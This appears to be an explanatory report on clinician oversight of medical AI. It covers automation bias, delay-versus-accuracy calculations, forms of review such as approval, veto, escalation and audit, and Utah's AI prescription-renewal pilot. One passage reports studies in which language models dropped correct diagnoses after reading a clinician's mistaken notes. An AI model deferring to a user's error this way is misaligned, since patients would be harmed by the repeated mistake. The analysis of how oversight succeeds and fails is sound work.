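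However, "trusted" meant only that a physician ranked the answer first of the three. Every case had to have a first place, so when all three models were wrong, a wrong answer came first. A physician who ranked the answers at random would have "trusted" a third of the wrong ones. The 23.9% is therefore a poor measure of how often a doctor would carry out a wrong order. The low figure for distrust has the same problem, because the right answer only had to rank above two others, and doctors in a clinic don't see three answers side by side.

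Warnings can help doctors who review AI recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases, again with errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the AI's general accuracy and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors. If other models can detect doubtful advice, a hospital could also use them to decide which orders need a doctor's review.

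Automation bias may be weaker in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the AI's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against copying, but it would also be expected if the doctors had paid the chatbot little attention.

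### Rejecting right advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. A randomized trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, suggests how much accuracy doctors can lose this way. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, either with a language model and their usual references or with the references alone. Doctors with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

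A doctor who adopted the model's answers would have gained far more than two points. But the gap doesn't prove that the doctors rejected good advice, because some may never have asked the question that would have produced it.

Chat records from *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomized study of doctors handling clinical consultations, show that the AI made many appropriate recommendations that the doctors saw but left out of their plans. The doctors did a little better with AI than without it but still scored below the leading models working alone. When they used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with it, so some may have skimmed its answers rather than deliberately overruled them.

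Yet the same study is evidence against removing the doctor. If the doctors had added all the AI's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI. They must therefore have known some useful things that the AI missed. Better ways of combining the two might keep the useful contributions of both.

The clinical officers in the Kenyan trial, who were treating real patients, also sometimes ignored good advice. They had to decide on their own whether to believe a warning, and acting on a false one would have made the patient pay for an unneeded test or drug.

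Doctors can also make the AI's advice worse before they receive it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of current language models, then added notes from an imaginary clinician who had not thought of the right diagnosis. Although told to do their own analysis, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average when they had the notes. GPT-4o's rate fell by nearly 30 points, while that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

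Good notes from an expert raised the figure by 20.4 points, though partly because they contained the answer. A doctor who wants a second opinion from an AI should probably get its answer before telling it her own. Otherwise, she may take its agreement as confirmation when it has only repeated her mistake.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer also has to be able to do the task herself. The best-known evidence that relying on AI erodes doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. At the end of 2021, the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, doctors used it or worked without it depending on the date of the examination.

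The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

Deskilling could explain this. Doctors who get used to a box appearing around each growth may search less carefully when there is no box. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so other changes could also explain it.

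One possible explanation is workload. The centers carried out another 734 examinations with AI in the later period, which brought the total to 1,382, or 74% more than before. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without AI in the earlier period. AI should have helped them find more, which suggests that something else had also changed. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas or conditions were worse, unless three months of using AI had harmed the doctors' skills so much that AI could not make up for it.

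The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups without it. It would also test them again after a period of practice, because a skill that returns in a week is a much smaller problem than one lost permanently.

If deskilling is real, it will make automation bias worse over time. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers were twice as likely as beginners to resist a wrong rating. A hospital that relied on its reviewers' experience could gradually lose it without noticing, because the reviewers would agree with the AI more and more. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients in an international survey thought AI in endoscopy needed a doctor's oversight, presumably from a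 doctor who could still find a growth without AI.

Having doctors make their own assessment first might preserve their skills, though it would take some extra time. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment that tried this. Assessing first did not make the doctors better at overseeing the AI, but the experiment did not test whether it would preserve their skills over the years.

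### A flawed safeguard

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), published in *The BMJ* in May, is the most direct criticism of clinician review as a safeguard. It describes a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

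Agreeing with the AI is easier and safer for the specialist, even when she is fairly sure it is wrong. Toro-Tobon argues that review rests on the "fragile assumption" that busy clinicians can reliably detect the errors of complex software while also caring for patients. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review, but in Toro-Tobon's view it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

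Abulibdeh (2026) similarly argues in *Who's really in the loop?*, published in *The Lancet*, that oversight often amounts to a quick approval and reassures more than it protects. One reason is that a single reviewer cannot see some failures. Suppose an update makes an AI miss 1 in 20 serious conditions instead of 1 in 50. A doctor who sees one such patient a week would expect one miss a year before the update and two or three after it, and would probably attribute the difference to chance. A hospital that pooled the results of 100 doctors could notice the change within months. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* likewise concludes that hospitals and developers may be better placed than doctors to detect such failures.

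These arguments show that a doctor's signature doesn't prove anyone checked the decision, but not that patients would be safer without the signature. Abulibdeh wants communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems and wants institutions to carry more of the liability, which is different from letting the software act alone. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists what a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Most of the experiments gave reviewers the authority but little else, so their results may reflect poor review more than what review could achieve.

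### Rare catastrophic errors

The best argument for keeping a reviewer who lowers average accuracy is that the average gives every error equal weight, regardless of the harm it could cause. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 prescriptions and makes 100 errors, of which 95 are minor, such as a slightly low dose, and 5 could kill, such as ten times the right dose. A doctor who reviews them all corrects 40 of the minor errors and 4 of the potentially fatal ones, but also introduces minor errors into 100 prescriptions that were correct.

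| | AI alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 95 | 155 |
| Potentially fatal errors | 5 | 1 |
| Prescriptions without an error | 99.0% | 98.4% |

The doctor's review prevented 4 potentially fatal errors but introduced 60 minor ones. That makes it worthwhile if one potentially fatal error is worse than 15 slightly wrong doses, and few patients would disagree that it is. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that she should stop reviewing, because she introduced more errors than she prevented.

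Reviewers may catch the worst errors more often than the rest, because software can make mistakes that no doctor would. One program reportedly mistook a hemoglobin level for a measure of blood sugar and diagnosed diabetes. Such mistakes can be obvious even to a reviewer who is much less accurate than the AI overall. *First, do NOHARM* found that doctors scored below the leading models but made different mistakes from the AI they used, which is consistent with this idea.

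AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes errors, and so miss the few that occur. A doctor who has approved 2,000 correct prescriptions in a row may approve the next one without reading the dose. The AI's errors may also look reasonable, as when it recommends a standard drug for a patient whose allergy is recorded only in an old letter.

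Reviewers can also introduce potentially fatal errors. If just 4 of the doctor's 100 mistakes withheld a drug that a patient urgently needed, she would have added as many of these errors as she removed. Where the worst errors are obvious, a simple program might catch them without her. For example, a limit on the maximum dose would stop a tenfold overdose every time, even when a tired reviewer might miss it.

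Existing experiments can't settle whether a clinician's review corrects or adds errors, because they use too few cases and seldom separate errors by severity. A hospital could start by recording each order as the AI wrote it, each change the reviewer made and what happened to the patient. Specialists who didn't know which version came from the AI could then judge how much harm each would have done. They would also need to examine some of the patients, since the Nigerian study found that doctors reading notes often disagreed with doctors who had seen the patient.

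A randomized trial of clinician review would have to be very large. If 5 in 10,000 orders were potentially fatal without review and review halved that rate, the trial would need about 94,000 orders in each group to detect the difference reliably. It would also need a second check to stop dangerous orders from reaching patients in the group without review.

A cheaper test would be to plant errors, as airports do when they add images of weapons to luggage scans to see whether screeners notice. A hospital could slip fictional dangerous orders into the reviewers' queue and block any that they approved. About 100 would be enough to estimate the share that reviewers catch to within 10 percentage points. The planted errors would have to be rare, perhaps 1 in 1,000 orders, because reviewers who expect a mistake in every second case will be far more alert than usual. The hospital should run the same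 orders through an automatic dose and allergy check, since reviewers contribute only by catching errors which that check misses. It should also plant some unusual orders that are correct and urgent, to measure how often reviewers cancel a treatment that a patient needs.

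## What different forms of oversight cost in time

A reviewer who corrects more errors than she adds can still do harm if patients get worse while they wait for her. To judge whether review is worthwhile, a hospital has to compare the harm that review prevents with the harm that the wait causes.

### A break-even rule

Review helps patients when:

(errors caught − correct decisions wrongly overturned) × harm per wrong decision > harm from waiting

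In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI makes treatment decisions for 1,000 patients and gets 10% of them wrong. A doctor checks every decision, catches half of the 100 errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the 900 correct decisions. She removes 50 errors and adds 18, so her review reduces the number of wrong decisions by 32. At an average of 0.2 deaths per wrong decision, that prevents 6.4 deaths. If each minute of delay causes 0.5 deaths across the group, review saves lives overall only if it delays treatment by less than 12.8 minutes.

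The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, with the same doctor and the same harms.

| AI's error rate | Errors caught | Errors added | Wrong decisions prevented | Deaths prevented, ignoring the wait | Break-even wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 16 | 84 | 16.8 | 33.6 minutes |
| 10% | 50 | 18 | 32 | 6.4 | 12.8 minutes |
| 5% | 25 | 19 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 minutes |
| 2% | 10 | 19.6 | −9.6 | −1.9 | None |

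As the AI improves, the time available for review shrinks. Once the AI's error rate falls below about 3.8%, review by this doctor adds wrong decisions even with no delay. At a 2% error rate, it adds 9.6.

The harm from delay varies far more than the error rate does. The New York estimate for sepsis is that an hour's delay adds about 6 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 0.1 a minute, so the doctor in the 10% example would have 64 minutes before the delay outweighed the benefit of her review. In cardiac arrest, the first minute of delay could cause 100 deaths per 1,000 patients, so she would have four seconds, or 19 seconds if every wrong decision killed the patient.

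For simplicity, the rule assumes that each minute of waiting is equally harmful, that every patient waits equally long, and that a doctor who hurries is as accurate as one who takes her time. It also assumes that the errors the doctor adds are as harmful as those she catches, and changing this assumption can reverse the result. If each added error causes only 0.05 deaths, review that takes less than two minutes prevents about one death even when the AI is wrong 2% of the time.

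Most of the inputs have not been measured. Estimates of how many errors reviewers catch and introduce come mainly from experiments on images and written cases, not live orders. Nobody knows the average number of deaths per wrong AI decision. Researchers have estimated the harm from delay for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, but a hospital would have to guess for many others.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) does a similar calculation for management consultants. On a task poorly suited to GPT-4, consultants who used it after an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner, but the share of wrong answers rose by 24.5 percentage points. Using the AI saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The calculation can use minutes alone because a consultant can redo a report, but some medical errors can't be undone, so a hospital also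 has to count deaths and disability.

### Reading time and queueing time

Clinicians can read a case quickly. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), clinicians working from a prepared summary judged the urgency of readings that patients had sent from home in a median of 7 to 28 seconds, depending on the clinician. An AI agent took 94.5 seconds, but it had to gather the data itself.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, timed three intensive care clinicians as they predicted from records which patients would die. A prediction took a median of 3.4 minutes, and reviewing an AI's prediction for the same patient took another 1.2 minutes. A reviewer who had not just read the record would probably need longer.

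Patients also wait while the reviewing doctor handles other cases. Suppose each review takes exactly three minutes and orders arrive at random, one every four minutes on average. By a standard queueing formula, an order waits 4.5 minutes on average before the doctor opens it, so the average total delay is 7.5 minutes. If orders arrive every 3 minutes and 20 seconds instead, the total delay rises to 16.5 minutes. In the 10% example, that small increase in workload would make review do more harm than good.

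### Five forms of oversight

A hospital can reduce the delay by letting some decisions take effect before anyone reviews them.

| Form of oversight | Delay it adds | Errors it can still reverse | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Queueing and reading time for every patient | Any error the reviewer notices | Orders pile up, or she approves them without checking |
| Timed veto | At most the length of the veto window | Errors she notices before the window closes | She is busy, and the error goes ahead |
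| Escalation of uncertain cases | Queueing and reading time for escalated patients | Errors in the escalated cases | The AI is confident and wrong |
| Batch review afterwards | None | Errors that have not yet done permanent harm | The harm comes before the review |
| Audit of a sample | None | Few of the errors themselves, but it can prevent similar ones | Rare errors escape the sample, and patterns take time to appear |

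### Approval before action

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an approval system built around Google's AMIE. This version, guardrailed AMIE, interviews the patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or personal medical advice. A second program checks every message for such advice before the patient sees it. The AI then writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A primary care doctor later reviews both, edits them if needed, and either approves the message or arranges to follow up with the patient.

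Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews as the AI, under the same restrictions. After review, the right diagnosis was at the top of the list in 82% of the AI's cases, 53% of the doctors' and 63% of the other group's. Vedadi and colleagues say the test probably underestimates clinicians, who aren't used to taking a history without giving advice.

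Reviewing the AI's work took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could handle about two-thirds more patients. This would help a clinic with a long waiting list, but the clinic could still handle only as many patients as its doctors had time to review. The later study did not measure how long real patients would wait for approval.

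The doctors approved the AI's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93% of scenarios. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. On diagnosis alone, the doctors' review would fail the break-even test even if it took no time. However, the doctors often added advice about when a patient needed more urgent care, and one such addition could matter more than several slightly worse lists of diagnoses.

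### A timed veto

A veto window limits the delay. In the 10% example, a three-minute window causes at most 1.5 deaths per 1,000 patients. If the doctor checks 60% of the orders in time, she prevents about 3.8 deaths, for a net gain of 2.3 lives. If she checks none, the window still causes up to 1.5 deaths and prevents none, but the number can't grow as it can with an approval queue. The window adds no delay if the action can start immediately and be stopped later, as when software pages a catheter team.

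Vedadi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at the telehealth company Alan, whose chat assistant, Mo, answers patients' medical questions. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. Fifteen minutes would be too long in the 10% example, but Alan excludes high-risk conversations.

A doctor can also watch the AI continuously. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 real patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every chat by screen sharing and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the conversation might cause harm. Afterwards, the doctor corrected any errors with the patient.

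None of the doctors had to stop a chat, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3 in 100. Clinic staff had also ruled out emergencies beforehand. Watching adds no delay, but it saves the doctor little or no time because they have to be there for the whole chat. It is a reasonable way to test a new system, but it can't relieve a shortage of doctors.

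### Escalating uncertain cases

With escalation, only patients for whom the AI's confidence is low have to wait. Bao and colleagues tested this with Decision2Care, an experimental agent for emergency and intensive care. Decision2Care gives a probability to every option on a preset list, such as tests or diagnoses, whereas most medical agents write out their reasoning as text, which may omit what led to a decision. A separate program then applies fixed rules to the probabilities. For instance, it carries out the most probable action, and it orders a laboratory test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 50%.

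The menu prevents the agent from inventing a test or drug, though it can still choose the wrong one. The agent also records each question, the information it had, the probabilities and the rule it applied. For one patient with a blood clot in the lungs, the recorded probability of a clot rose from 45% after an abdominal scan to 96% after a chest scan. A reviewer can remove a result and run the case again in seconds to see whether the decision changes.

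The researchers tested the agent on the records of 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. They set the confidence threshold so that the agent would keep about half the cases.

| | Cases | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent | 269 | 265 (98.5%) | 4 |
| Sent for review | 277 | 210 (75.8%) | 67 |

If the doctor from the break-even example reviewed all 546 cases, about 45 errors would remain. If only the 277 uncertain cases were escalated to her, she would have about half as much work, and about 42 errors would remain because she would have fewer chances to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. This assumes that she is as good at the difficult cases as at the easy ones, which may be too optimistic.

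The four confident errors would have reached patients without review. In each, the agent's confidence jumped after a single imaging report. One report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the agent adopted that diagnosis for a patient whose recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis. The log makes such an error easier to explain afterwards but doesn't alert anyone at the time.

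When the researchers replaced the most important test results with normal ones, the agent kept only 4% of cases, as it should, but it was wrong in about one in six of those. The whole test used past records, and Bao and colleagues did not establish that the agent's confidence is well calibrated. They say future studies need to measure the cost of reviewing escalated cases.

Decision2Care finished a case in a median of 2.2 seconds, while agents built on language models took more than 90. The most accurate of those agents was right in 91.7% of cases, compared with 86.5% for Decision2Care. If the harms are the same as in the break-even example, Decision2Care's speed would save about 0.8 lives per 1,000 patients, but its extra errors would cause about 10 deaths per 1,000. A faster agent is worth using only if it is nearly as accurate as the slower one, or if it refers doubtful cases to someone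 else.

### What prescribers say they would accept

*The Clinician's Veto* (June 2026), by Eileanor LaRocco of the University of Virginia and colleagues, reports a survey of 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Few supported letting AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for uncomplicated patients and 14% for medically complex ones. It was 5% or less for refills of high-risk drugs and for new prescriptions of any kind.

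The researchers then asked about escalation based on calibrated confidence. About two-thirds (67.4%) answered that they "would not permit AI agents to prescribe drugs without it". The question offered no option for people who oppose AI prescribing in any form, and many of them probably chose this one, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds would permit AI prescribing with such escalation.

The clinicians also rated the safety of two systems on a scale where 3 meant as safe as a system that never escalates. The system with calibrated confidence scored 3.7, and the one with uncalibrated confidence scored 2.1. The clinicians evidently thought unreliable escalation was worse than none, perhaps because it would give false reassurance. They disagreed on who should set the threshold, but only 5.3% chose the AI company.

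The survey distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is *aleatoric* when the case itself is ambiguous, as when the evidence supports several drugs about equally. It is *epistemic* when the AI lacks relevant information, as when its training data included few similar patients. About 60% of the clinicians said the two kinds require fundamentally different approaches to review.

| What the AI should show the clinician | Several drugs are reasonable | Few similar patients in the training data |
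|---|---|---|
| Competing options, with the AI's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestion in the second situation to prevent automation bias. This is sensible but slower, because the clinician has to work the case out from the beginning. Patients with unusual cases will wait longest.

The researchers also asked who is responsible when a patient has a serious reaction to a drug that an AI prescribed. In two scenarios, the AI acted without telling anyone how confident it was. In the other two, it reported its confidence and escalated the case, and a clinician agreed with the prescription. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. On average, they held organizations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than individuals in all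 four scenarios. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed anyway. Patients always got the lowest rating, even though they had consented to the AI.

LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can see the AI's confidence. But in the scenarios where they could see it, a clinician had also reviewed and approved the prescription, which is a good reason to hold the clinician responsible whatever the AI displayed. When the AI had escalated, its confidence level changed the clinician's responsibility rating by only 0.16 points.

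Respondents came mostly from one university hospital system, and people with strong objections may have been more likely to answer. One respondent commented that when a system handles refills autonomously, clinicians who no longer see the requests may lose track of which patients are due for a visit.

The paper's broadest claim is that safe AI prescribing needs calibrated escalation, separate handling of the two kinds of uncertainty and a traceable record of each decision. These safeguards, it argues, remove much of what "autonomy" usually means and make the system more like closely supervised decision support.

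This is true only of the escalated cases. Decision2Care would have diagnosed 49% of its cases without a clinician's prior approval, and the share might be much higher for routine refills. How much autonomy remains therefore depends on the escalation threshold.

LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that narrowly limiting what the AI may do might be a simpler way to provide safety, since confidence scores can be unreliable in real clinics. But they argue that an AI with authority to prescribe still needs some signal of when to stop for each decision.

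### Review after the fact

In batch review, the AI acts immediately and a doctor checks the day's decisions together. If she does this at the end of an eight-hour shift, an error goes uncorrected for four hours on average. With a blood pressure prescription, the patient would probably take one wrong pill at most. If the AI wrongly withheld antibiotics from patients with sepsis, a four-hour delay would cause about 24 more deaths per 1,000 patients, by the New York estimate. Batch review takes as much of the doctor's time as approval does, but she can choose when to do it and start with the riskiest orders.

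An audit takes less time than reviewing every decision because doctors check only a sample. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a day, and doctors check 50 of them and recognize every error. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 5%, a week's sample would contain 17 or 18 errors instead of 7, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. By then the update would have caused 210 extra errors. An error that occurs once in 2,000 prescriptions would appear in the sample about every 40 days, after affecting some 20 patients.

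Thorough auditing can take a lot of time. For *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, writing 1,646 scoring guides to evaluate an AI agent on 823 cases, or about 34 minutes per guide. A language model wrote guides for the same cases for about $14 in total, but a model may miss the same errors as the agent it is grading.

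### When nobody answers

Several proposals would make oversight stricter as the stakes rise. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, propose that high-risk or irreversible actions trigger human intervention, with a record of who intervened. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, would require a clinician's explicit approval for high-impact decisions and would track how often clinicians override the AI. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends more oversight for decisions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse.

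These rules consider the harm from a wrong decision but not the harm from waiting. A clot-dissolving drug for a stroke is high-risk and irreversible, so it would need approval, but it works best when given early. If a specialist can look at the scan within a few minutes, approval is worth the delay, because the drug could kill a patient who is bleeding in the brain. The hospital also needs a rule for what the software does if nobody responds.

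If nobody answers a request for approval, the safer default depends on whether acting wrongly or failing to act would do more harm. A defibrillator should deliver the shock, but software that proposes a clot-dissolving drug should call a second specialist. A hospital can decide in advance, for each kind of decision, what the default is and how long the software should wait before using it.

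## Who may permit an AI to treat patients

A hospital can set rules for an AI system only if the law lets it use the system. In the United States, the states decide who may practice medicine and prescribe drugs, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices, including some software, companies may sell. An AI that prescribes does a practitioner's job and may also be a device, so a state's permission may not be enough. Utah was the first state to test this.

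### What Utah agreed to

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state waives certain rules for a limited trial of a new product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it cannot waive a rule unless the agency that regulates the field also signs. For medicine, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

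The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Despite its title, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract signed in October 2025. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026. For 12 months, Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. It could not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

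In Utah, the Division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company kept to the contract, but the state did not license the AI. The Division also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI had authorized.

Under the contract, doctors' oversight would shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would check every renewal before it went out, and for the next 1,000, after it went out. From then on, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

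### How a renewal works

Suppose a man in rural Utah has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. He goes through these steps on Doctronic's website:

1. He creates an account and proves his identity through an outside verification company.
2. He photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is his.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.
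4. The AI asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any laboratory tests he should have had.
5. The AI compares his answers with clinical guidelines. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor who works for Doctronic.
6. In the first phase, a doctor must approve the recommendation. The prescription then goes to his pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer it back to a Doctronic doctor.

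The service costs $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

### The 99.2% figure

In its application, Doctronic cited a study in which its AI's treatment plan agreed with a clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's own scientists wrote the study, and no independent expert had reviewed it, according to the news agency AP. The 500 cases were urgent-care visits by phone or video, where patients usually have a new problem. The study did not test whether the AI would detect that a drug someone had taken for years was no longer safe.

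Another result from the same study also makes the figure less impressive. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so they disagreed about roughly 95 patients, yet their treatment plans differed for only four. The study therefore counted the plans as aligned in at least 91 cases where the AI and the clinician thought different illnesses were most likely. That can be reasonable, since rest and fluids suit many infections, but it suggests that plans were easy to match.

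Eric Bressman, who co-wrote the earlier licensing proposal, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The state could answer that the first phase was a safe way to collect such data because a doctor checked every renewal. That is a fair defense of the first phase, but the 99.2% figure does not justify moving beyond it.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on April 20, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its main argument was that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to check each time whether the dose is still right and whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made the same argument in a letter in May.

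The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. They also reminded the board, which advises Utah on licensing doctors, that its role was advisory. The board therefore could not stop the AI pilot.

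The board's chair, Alan Smith, told AP he was worried about the blood thinners on Doctronic's list, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The AI might miss the ulcer because Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed but not the rest of the medical record.

A full record might show failing kidneys, falling blood pressure or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, the office acknowledged that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, without requiring either. It estimated that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people who most need another way to get their pills. The office also argued that the list already left out the riskiest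 drugs, that pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a full record, and that doctors were reviewing every renewal.

The last reason is the weakest. A doctor who sees only what the AI has gathered can't catch a kidney problem that the patient didn't mention. The review before each renewal is also due to end in the second phase, when the missing records will matter even more.

The office did propose stricter rules for some drugs. The AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners, and patients taking them would need recent laboratory results and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. The office also recommended removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug.

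The office weighs these risks against an estimated 125,000 US deaths a year from patients not taking their medicines. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug. Faster renewals won't help them or people who stop because of side effects, so the pilot could prevent only a small share of these deaths even if it worked perfectly.

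### Whether doctors still check every renewal

Doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal in October 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Origo (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026). AP had reported the same in July, when the company expected to move to automatic renewals soon. Descriptions of the pilot as "autonomous" therefore refer to what the contract would eventually allow.

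The delay may be partly due to the state lengthening the first phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 reviewed cases in total. It now needs 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the office must approve each advance. The change is sensible because 250 good decisions about allergy pills are little evidence of good decisions about blood thinners. But even if a group had no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1 in 83.

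The original 12-month term ran out in October, and the office says any extension requires a new decision.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months. The table scales them to 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, where the doctor wanted more information |
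| Escalate to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, where the doctor thought the AI was overly cautious |

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could raise the AI's approval rate above 91% but not lower it, because it left out the 655 renewals that the first doctors had approved. Second doctors would probably have questioned some of those too.

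Neither figure would meet the standard Utah set for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions in a separate pilot. Legion's AI must agree with clinicians more than 98% of the time before it can send renewals without prior review, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Agreement must reach 99% in the next 1,000 cases. Doctronic's contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

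The doctors who reviewed the renewals worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. The results also measure agreement rather than patient outcomes. After about three months, the office reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. Measuring outcomes later is risky, because the best time to find out whether the 65 disputed renewals would have harmed anyone is while a doctor can still stop them.

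### From renewals to new prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI can diagnose a condition and start treatment. The pilot uses Nolla Health's app, which treats mild to moderate acne in adults. The patient scans their face and fills in a medical history. The app then rates the severity of the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

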